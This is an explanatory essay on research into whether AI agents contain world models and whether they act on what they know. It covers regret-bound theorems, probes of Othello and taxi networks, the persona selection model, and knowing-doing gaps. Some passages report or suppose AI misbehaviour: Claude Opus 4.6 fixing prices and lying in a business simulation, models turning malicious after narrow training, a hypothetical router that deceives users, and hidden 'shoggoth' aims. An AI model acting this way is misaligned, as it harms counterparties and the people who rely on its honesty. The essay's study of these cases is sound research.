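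The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means a rule that takes the history so far and the current goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it was trained or what is inside it, only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. This is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best one. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

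Suppose a robot of this kind can push a sticky door, and each push opens the door 70% of the time. An outsider who does not know this figure can work it out by offering the robot a choice between two options. In the first, the robot raises its left arm, then pushes the door on ten separate occasions, and succeeds if the door opens at most k times. In the second, it raises its right arm before the ten pushes and succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chances by choosing the likelier option. The arm it raises commits it to that option and shows the outsider which one it chose.

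| k | Left arm: at most k openings | Right arm: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect robot raises its right arm for every k up to 6 and its left arm from 7 onwards. The outsider increases k until the choice switches, then divides that k by the number of pushes, which gives 7/10 = 0.7. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which hardly matters when there are many pushes.) The outsider needs to see only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to push the door. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state, the outsider can recover all the transition probabilities.

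A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The general bound on the error is

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability. Suppose P is 0.5, the agent is perfect, and the goals involve 100 attempts. Each attempt adds two to the depth, one for getting into position to act and one for the result, and the opening signal adds another, so n is 201. The largest possible error is √(0.5/200) = 0.05. This is a cautious guarantee, since a perfect agent would in fact switch at 50 and reveal the probability exactly.

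When δ is 0.9, the agent is guaranteed only a tenth of the best success rate, and the bound at the same depth grows to 0.16. At a depth of 2,001, the bound falls back to 0.05. Even a poor agent must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it maintains this level of performance on long enough goals.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability. The agent might not distinguish such an event from an impossible one, which could matter a great deal if the event were a fire.

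Richens and colleagues conclude that model-free training does not avoid the difficulty of learning a world model, because any general agent it produces will have learned one. They also take the theorem to imply that where the world is too open or unpredictable for anyone to learn a good model, no agent is guaranteed to do well on long goals it has not practised. They hope that people will extract models from capable agents and use them to check plans before the agents act.

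### A test on imperfect agents

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is unrealistic, so the researchers tried the method on agents that did not satisfy it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, then trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for them.

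A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered much of the environment. With a maximum goal depth of 600, the average error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most. With a maximum depth of 10, it fell from 0.171 to 0.066.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The algorithm had no access to these estimates, so the experiment was a fair test of whether an outsider can reconstruct a hidden model from choices alone. Since it did not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one, Richens and colleagues rely for that claim on the theorem and on other researchers' evidence that networks trained with model-free methods develop internal models, and in some cases appear to plan.

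### How much an agent needs to know

Agents with only immediate goals do not need a model. Suppose two buttons can open a gate, and the agent's goal is always for the gate to be open, or shut, right after its next action. To act optimally, it must know which button is more likely to have the desired result, but not how likely. If the buttons are equally good, any choice is optimal, whether they open the gate every time or never, so the same policy could be optimal in worlds with completely different probabilities. *General agents contain world models* uses this kind of case to prove a second theorem, that no algorithm could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

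An agent that has to cope with changes in its environment needs to know more than one that only faces new goals. Suppose two dials in a control room always move together. An agent that can predict both can steer them to any reading without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know this if someone disconnects one of them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

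The original theorem covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. Santiago Cifuentes removed both restrictions in February 2026, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. If an agent acts partly at random, the outsider looks for the point where its more probable first action changes. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a fair coin between the two arms would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the outsider could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The error bound is also somewhat looser. For a probability of 0.5 and 100 attempts with no regret, it is about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

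The result holds even for an agent that cannot see. The goals have no deadline, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as required. Once it has chosen an option, it can do as well as a robot with perfect sight, but it still has to know how often the door opens to choose the right one.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The robot could achieve its goal without ever finding out. If its goals were about its observations rather than the true state of the world, and everything looked the same to it, it could be a perfect agent with no knowledge of its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

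Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The outsider can ask the robot to choose between an unbroken run of openings and an unbroken run of failures, instead of counting how often the door opens in ten pushes. With the 70% door, a perfect robot prefers three openings in a row (34%) to a single failure (30%), but prefers a single failure to four openings in a row (24%). From those two choices, the outsider can tell that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

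### From a model back to an agent

The original theorem, in *General agents need world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues, shows only that competence implies a world model. Slides for a conference presentation of the theorem include the line "Agents = World models", but the proof starts with a policy that responds to goals and finds a model in it. It therefore gives no reason to think that a model alone would produce a policy or a goal.

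Richens and colleagues compare their problem with two older ones. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues find the model from a policy and the goals it was given. Each problem requires two of the three to find the third, so a model alone does not determine a policy.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might also learn an accurate model of its environment but perform badly because it makes mistakes in planning. It could then violate the regret bound, and the algorithm might fail to detect what the agent knew.

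It is also unclear what it means for an agent to "contain" a model. Suppose an engineer works out the best first action for each goal about the door and stores the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its actions in this table will choose perfectly between the two options. The outsider can recover the figure of 0.7 from the robot's choices, although the figure appears nowhere in the table and the robot never predicts anything. Similarly, a stranger who knew which train a commuter would catch for every possible appointment could reconstruct much of the timetable, even if the commuter acted from habit and could not recall any departure times.

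The paper acknowledges this limit. Its theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and the paper makes no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Flint's difficulty with mutual information also applies here, because turning the choices into a model depends partly on the outsider's algorithm. Thobani would also require predictions that represent something in the world and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The robot with the table would not meet that standard. To find out whether an agent does, researchers have to examine its internal workings, for example by altering a stored representation and checking whether the agent's actions change to match.

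For each probability, the theorem's proof needs competence on only about as many goals as there are attempts, and a table covering those goals would be small. The number of possible goals grows astronomically with their depth, which is a good reason to expect a general agent to compute its choices from something more compact than a table. A world model is an obvious candidate, but this argument is separate from the theorem.

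Brooks's position is partly compatible with the theorem. A robot made entirely of reflexes could in principle satisfy the theorem without any component that stores a map or makes a forecast. But if it were competent at enough long goals, its reflexes together would have to encode how its surroundings respond to its actions, and its designers or training would have had to put that information there.

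## Language models: knowledge, characters and agency

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text, without giving it a task to carry out in the world. The model receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to raise the probability of the actual next word. A model might learn to predict text from patterns of phrasing alone. To test whether it also learns about the things that text describes, researchers first used board games, where they could check the answer.

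### Reading the board from inside

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip the opposing discs they trap. Othello-GPT, the small language model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), was trained on lists of moves that never showed the board. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even though which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs already in place.

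The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of these colours. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small separate program that estimates some fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where each h is an activation. Researchers fit the w's and b to examples for which they know the fact, then test the probe on new examples.

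The first Othello probes were slightly more complicated than this. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% when the network had random weights. The random network is a necessary comparison because a list of moves contains plenty of information about the board, and a probe can recover some of it even from a network with random weights.

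Linear probes did badly at reading the board from the Othello network's activations until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so the pattern for "black" reverses with every move, and a linear probe for colour fails. What a probe finds depends partly on the probe's own ability. A complicated probe could itself work out the board from the moves, so success with a linear probe is more convincing evidence that the network represents the board.

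The researchers also edited the activations to change a disc on the network's internal board, and the network switched to moves that were legal on the edited board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports the same two results, a readable board and successful edits, for a model that learned chess from real games.

General-purpose language models contain maps too. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) describes linear probes that estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 for their names. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found directions in activation space that represent spatial relations such as left, right and above. Shifting a model's activations along these directions changed its answers about where an object was.

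A model can get a map like this quite cheaply. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found similar maps in word embeddings, much simpler models that learn only from how often words appear near each other. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how common each one is and how far apart they are in the year:

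P(i and j together) = P(i) × P(j) × C(time between i and j)

Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern in the embeddings will then be a circle, with month number m at an angle of 30m degrees. The same reasoning shows that the embeddings of towns will form a map if nearby towns appear together more often than distant ones. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

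A map is no less accurate for being compiled from word counts, but these results show that a model can have a map without having reasoned about geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose stricter criteria. They count a world model as "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read the same facts from the network's input. They also don't accept perfect predictions as proof, since in a simple game a lookup table could supply them. Their criteria cover only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet them without any model of what an action would do.

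### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also find information that doesn't affect what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, gives the example of "leftover" information from an early step that no later step uses. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as they did with Othello.

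The two tests often give different results. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six sizes of the language model Pythia at eight points in training. A probe could already read the variable that a task depended on almost perfectly at the earliest point. Xun also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, but this had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage. The variable was probably easy to read from the prompt, since the probes succeeded so early in training. Xun also pushed in only one direction at one place in the network, so a more elaborate edit might have worked.

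Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a model they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of "features", patterns that each tend to stand for one thing. Only about 12% of the features the probe relied on most were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers from true to false or the reverse. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

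Models can also fail to use information they have just learned from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to positions on a grid and showed models only the sequence of words visited on a long random walk across it. The models' activations gradually came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models mostly failed to apply simple rules such as "the answer is the word two squares down". They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the difficulty was not the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". The leading commercial models of 2025, which reason in writing before they answer, could often apply such rules to words arranged in a line, but their accuracy dropped sharply on grids.

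A language model can contain a fact the way an atlas does, without any part of the model reading it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that a probe could find the right answer about 74% of the time on questions the model had just got wrong.

### Planets and taxis

Language models are less reliable about what actions do than about where things are. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models predict changes in a simulated environment poorly when only prompted, and much better after further training on the task. *From Word to World* (2025) describes such training, in which models learned to predict an environment's next response from the history and the latest action. In *World Agent* (2026), researchers had eight models run a simulated world in which events had to have consistent consequences. All eight were weakest at checking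 causal relations.

Very accurate predictions don't prove that a model has learned the laws behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The forces the network predicted fitted a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

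Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. Their network could then predict orbits well. When given a long stretch of a planet's path, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When given only the most recent positions, it represented forces. Both versions could predict the orbit, but only the second had the kind of model that would help someone work out what happens if a rocket pushes on the planet.

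*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) makes the opposite mistake of inferring a bad model from bad behaviour. It describes language models trained on lists of turns from taxi rides through Manhattan. Each list began with the starting point and the destination. The best network made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers drew from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and its navigation broke down when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that its world model was incoherent.

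Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the best network, which had learned from random walks through the streets, and found an accurate map. They could tell from the activations which intersection the taxi was at, with at least 90% accuracy for nearly every intersection. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit.

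The network made illegal turns because it confused the current intersection with another. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the current intersection's pattern weakens. Another intersection's pattern can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

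They also found a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations. When they fixed it to point north, the taxi went north. Another network of the same size, trained on noisy versions of the shortest routes, had a working compass but a poor map. It completed 0.2% of the rides with forced detours, compared with 63.1% for the network with the good map.

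Although the walks were random, the network learned a compass because each record named the destination at the start, and knowing where a walk will end helps predict its next turn. If someone connected the network to a car that carried out the predicted turns, the same information would steer the car to an address.

### Who acts when a model writes an agent's lines

People write most text for a purpose, so a model that predicts text well has to capture something about people's purposes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a story continued by a pre-trained model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

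In the story, David chooses his words for their effect on his career, but the network produces them because they are a likely continuation. Given a different opening, it would write a David who helps Linda, or a Linda who takes revenge. Its information about David's aims is like the detective's list in Anscombe's story of the shopper. The list records what the shopper buys but doesn't lead the detective to buy anything.

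Marks and colleagues credit this way of thinking to several earlier writers. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. The same year, a pseudonymous writer called janus described a model as a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates. A simulator can produce a thief's plans without sharing the thief's goals. Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, describing what chatbots do as role play.

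One answer to the claim that a world model can contain its own goals is that a good model of people contains thousands of goals, many in conflict, but as facts about those people. Under the working definition of an agent, the pre-trained network is still a predictor, because it doesn't select its words for their effects on the world. Marks and colleagues mention, but don't pursue, an extreme view that even this network is an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends.

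### The persona selection model

A commercial chatbot also produces a character's lines. Developers arrange the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network predicts what the Assistant says next. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose that post-training mainly refines the network's representation of the Assistant's character. They call the characters a network can simulate "personas" and their account the "persona selection model".

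On the simplest version of this account, each training example works as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 10% to its being a saboteur. A conscientious programmer would leave a security hole in some code 5% of the time and a saboteur 50% of the time. If training then rewards the network for code with a hole in it, Bayes' rule gives

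P(saboteur | hole) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.53

A saboteur is now slightly more likely than not, and a saboteur would behave badly in other ways too. If the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, both characters would probably write it, and the probability of a saboteur would stay near 10%.

Experimental results match what this calculation suggests. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people, but the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

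The insecure code result is weaker support for the persona selection model than it first appears. Many programmers leave security holes through carelessness, so the persona selection model could also have explained a sloppy but well-meaning Assistant. A different result with the old bird names would have been harder to explain, since modern writers seldom use them.

Studies of the networks' internals provide more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues cite a study of a model that became malicious after narrow training. The feature with the most control over its bad behaviour was also active on quotations from "morally questionable characters" in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. This direction already existed in the pre-trained versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional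 people.

If the account is right, the Assistant has aims in the way that David does. Marks and colleagues ask whether these are the only aims in the system. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about what actions will lead to, and behaving in ways that bring the preferred states about. This is stricter than the working definition used so far, because it requires reasoning about consequences. They describe a range of possible answers:

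- All the agency belongs to the character. The network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, with no more interest in the Assistant's success than a computer has in a spreadsheet.
- A thin selection mechanism, or "router", adds some agency by choosing which character to simulate.
- The network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. Researchers often draw this network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a friendly mask.

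The router is the least obvious of these. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the network for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn a router that switches to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. With the router, the system would deceive people even though neither character does, because Bob doesn't know the results and Alice is never asked.

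In intermediate cases, the network might simulate an actor with private aims who plays the Assistant, or a story in which the Assistant will become corrupt without planning to.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of the agency belongs to characters. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities a network already has. Second, a network that can already simulate thousands of people pursuing goals can use that ability to produce the behaviour that post-training rewards, without learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks can learn to pursue goals without any characters to copy. DeepMind's later game-playing programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. Marks and colleagues think that much longer post-training could give language models more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to a character, though they saw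 no sign that their account had become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### What a coin toss can show

Some experiments in *The Persona Selection Model* bear on where a language model's aims are located. In one, the text comes entirely from the user, who sets a task that depends on a coin toss. The task is to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops as the coin lands, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

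The researchers repeated the test with 50 pairs of tasks, each with one task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and swapped which task was assigned to heads. The post-trained model gave a clearly higher probability to the outcome tied to the preferred task. The pre-trained version of the same model typically stayed near 50%, as a good predictor of coin tosses should.

This is good evidence against the view that post-training leaves the network a pure predictor with a clearer idea of the Assistant. The user is speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should have no influence on how the coin lands. But the result doesn't show whose preferences they are. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, it might have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits might affect how it predicts what other speakers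 say. The test also measures a forecast, and a system can make a biased forecast without trying to change the outcome, as a gambler does when he overrates a favourite horse.

However, outside the dialogue format, post-trained models usually continue a text much as pre-trained ones do. Given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with lines of formatting code instead of a poem, as though the sentence were part of a programmer's notebook file. If the network had strong aims of its own, one might expect to see them here, where it has no character to play. Marks and colleagues count this against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view, but it can't rule out aims that appear only in conversations or in unusual situations. In one exception to the pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the beginning of a recipe for anthrax, again with no dialogue, and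 changed the subject every time.

Comparisons of the networks' internal features leave the same question open. Most features represent similar things before and after post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% were new, and these often relate to behaviour that post-training introduces, such as refusing requests. Post-training therefore involves some learning from scratch. But the share of new features is a poor measure of their importance, since a single feature that triggers refusals could change thousands of conversations. It also doesn't show whether the new features belong to the Assistant or to something that controls the Assistant. Old features may also be easier to recognise than new ones, so researchers may tend to underestimate the change.

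Marks and colleagues consider the question open and think these observations give little evidence either way. But the results make it harder to argue that the network is purely a predictor, because a pure predictor would not predict that coins will land in the Assistant's favour. They also make it harder to argue that the network has strong aims of its own, because such a network would probably not respond to a request for a poem with formatting code.

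### Weights, prompt and code

A character's plans affect the world once a scaffold carries them out. Suppose a travel company gives a post-trained model tools for searching timetables and buying tickets, and a customer asks for the cheapest train to Lyon that arrives before noon. The model writes a search command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the results to the model's text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a command to buy a ticket. The parts of the agent come from three places:

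| | Weights | Prompt | Scaffold code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How railways and booking systems usually work | The customer's plans and a list of tools | Search results and saved notes |
| Goal | Lasting preferences, such as refusing to help with fraud | The cheapest train before noon | A spending limit |
| Choice | Probabilities for the next word | Instructions on how to proceed | A rule for picking a word, and checks that block some commands |
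| Action | None | None | Running the search and buying the ticket |

Even the choice of a word depends on a short program outside the network, which usually draws the word at random according to the probabilities the network produces. In one test of the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues attribute 6% of the illegal turns to unlucky draws, where the network had given all the illegal turns together a probability of less than 0.1%.

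The agent's goal comes partly from the prompt and partly from the weights. If the customer asks for the fastest train instead, the agent has a different goal, although its weights and code are the same. If the customer asks for help with a forged ticket, preferences from post-training may override the prompt. In a business simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The goal came from the prompt, but the knowledge that price-fixing is profitable and the readiness to do it must have come largely from the weights.

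None of this strictly requires post-training. Before post-training became routine, developers could get a rudimentary assistant from a pre-trained model by starting the prompt with examples of helpful conversations. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 version with fourteen examples. If a scaffold carried out this character's commands, the whole system would meet the working definition of an agent, at least roughly. It would select its actions for their effects because the character does. For example, a competent travel agent books a train because it will arrive on time, so a network that predicts such a person well will write a different command if the timetable changes.

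An agent like this would be fragile. A pre-trained model predicts mistakes if mistakes are what usually come next, and it may switch to another kind of document halfway through a task. It can also make the error in the two-box problem, treating its own guess as a sign that the expert it imitates knew something. Post-training makes the character more stable and more capable. It can also reward the results of the character's actions, which trains the network to produce whatever has those results.

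Neither stage guarantees that the character fits the scaffold around the model. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised a customer delivery "in person" and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could sensibly make that offer, and a model that had learned about shopkeepers from text would know how such deliveries go. But the scaffold gave the model no way to carry anything to anyone, so the model was wrong about its own abilities even though it understood what shopkeepers can do.

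## When a language model knows the right action and takes another

The model in the vending machine business made its mistake because it misjudged its own abilities, but a model can also act wrongly when it has the right information. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes small agents that read scientific papers. Such an agent may work out that the answer is probably in a different section, then repeat the search that just failed.

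The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a system has the right information and how often it acts on that information. To measure it, researchers have to score a model's knowledge and actions separately on the same decisions. Actions are easy to score if the right one is known, but knowledge is harder to score because researchers have to infer it from the model's writing or activations.

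### Correct sums and wrong buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, which first appeared in 2025, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) relied on what the model writes. They gave Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, a set of coloured buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own hidden average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Always pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far is risky, because a better one may have given an unluckily low reward on its first press or may not have been pressed at all.

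A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payout so far + α × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, N is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose α is 1, and the player has pressed blue 16 times for an average reward of 0.5 and red once for a reward of 0.2. Blue scores 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92 and red scores 0.2 + 1.68 = 1.88, so the rule selects red, although blue has the higher average reward. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the rule selects every button at least once.

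The researchers told the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores, and then act on them. They counted a calculation as correct if the button the model scored highest also had the highest true score. They didn't require exact numbers, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. They called a press "optimal" if it followed the rule, and "greedy" if the model instead pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

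About 89% of the calculations were correct. (The paper also gives 87%, and its detailed breakdown adds up to 90%.) The presses were much worse:

| Press after a correct calculation | Share of all presses | Share of presses after a correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 21.6% | 24% |
| Greedy | 58.1% | 64% |
| Other | 10.6% | 12% |

A greedy press picks the highest-scoring button among those already tried, so it can differ from the optimal press only while some button is untried. In most of its errors, therefore, the model correctly worked out that an untried button had the highest score, then pressed one it had already tried. The 89% is also less impressive than it sounds, because to be right in these rounds the model only had to notice that it had never pressed some button. The researchers tried stronger wording and explicit hints that an infinite score always wins, and got similar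 results.

The rule isn't always the best way to play. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained agents to imitate the rule and found that the agents came to outperform it by exploring less. With only 50 presses, staying with a good button can be sensible. But Gemma was instructed to follow the rule and had just done the calculation, so its presses still show that the calculation didn't determine which button it pressed.

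Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on two smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Training reinforced the written reasoning and button presses that led to higher payouts. With ten buttons available, the share that the 2-billion-weight model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Its regret, the gap between its winnings and those of the best possible player, also fell. The 9-billion-weight model improved too, although in one comparison it did better without the training. Schmied and colleagues suggest that 50 presses may have been too few for the extra exploration to improve results. Adding a reward bonus for trying each new button raised the share that the 2-billion-weight model tried from 50% to 70%.

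They conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their main evidence is that the smaller models chose better after it. But the comparison of calculations with presses comes from the 27-billion-weight model without this training, so the results don't show how much of the gap in the table reinforcement learning would close.

Models made close to optimal choices after the researchers had them try every button once at the start. When the researchers trained a model on records of the rule's presses, its regret was about as low as the rule's, so networks of this kind can evidently learn to follow the rule. Gemma could describe the rule, but it had a stronger tendency to press buttons that had already given a reward.

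### The key and the locked door

A model's written calculation may leave out things the model represents internally. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, therefore used probes, which estimate facts from a network's activations. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. It had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it was shown the whole maze, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. They recorded 3,194 decisions.

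They needed two estimates to compare the moves with what the model seemed to know and want. The probes gave a probability for each possible state of the game: where the model was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. To estimate preferences, the researchers fitted a value for each state that made the model's actual moves as likely as possible. They could then calculate

belief-action gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move taken)

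or, written out in full,

gap = max over moves a of [ Σ P(s) × V(s, a) ] − Σ P(s) × V(s, move taken)

where Σ means the sum over all states s, P(s) is the probability that the probes give to a state, and V(s, a) is the fitted value of the state that move a leads to from s. The first part is what an agent following the expected-utility formula would get with these beliefs and values. A gap of zero means that the model made the best move by its own apparent standards, even if that move was bad for reaching the goal.

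The researchers measured the gap twice. For the first measurement, they made the model choose a move before it had reasoned, and for the second they let it finish:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Exact square identified by the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Identified to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Moves predicted by the fitted values | 29.2% | 45.2% |

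Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its apparent beliefs, but it also made the model's location harder to read from the activations, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer representation of its location. By the end of the reasoning, the activations may have represented more about the next move than about the map.

The last row is a reason for caution, because the fitted values predicted moves poorly in states left out of the fitting. Before reasoning, they did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four moves, and after reasoning they still predicted fewer than half. They are a poor description of the model's preferences, if it had any stable ones. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

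The maze also provided evidence that doesn't depend on the fitted values. When the researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings, they found three cases where it correctly answered that a wall blocked one direction and then moved in that direction anyway. They also tracked which move it favoured during its reasoning, and found that it typically settled on one about halfway through. Before that, the favoured move changed several times, but rarely because the model had corrected a mistake about the maze. Only 14 of the 682 changes came with a change in whether any of its answers about the current state was right.

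Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the model's choice. In one experiment, they replaced the start of its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision. The model then gave the move from that other decision a probability of about 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%. In another, they added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when its confidence in its final move had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in about 10% of cases.

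Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers pushed activations towards a particular move at a place in the network where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. This produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Even replacing all the activations for the last twelve pieces of reasoning text redirected only 20.8% of choices.

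This contrast is not very surprising. The added sentence gave the model a conclusion, the correct move, rather than a fact about the maze. The probe detected how settled the choice was, which may be stored differently from the choice itself. The earlier reasoning was also still in the model's input, so the model may have been able to recover its original choice from it. Okcu and colleagues say only that their edits failed to control the move, not that the model never uses the information. Similar edits did redirect the Manhattan taxi network.

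### Hazards in patients' messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger gap, in a task where mistakes could hurt people. The researchers gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians judged that 144 of them did. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%. Yet a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper subtracts the first percentage from the second and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

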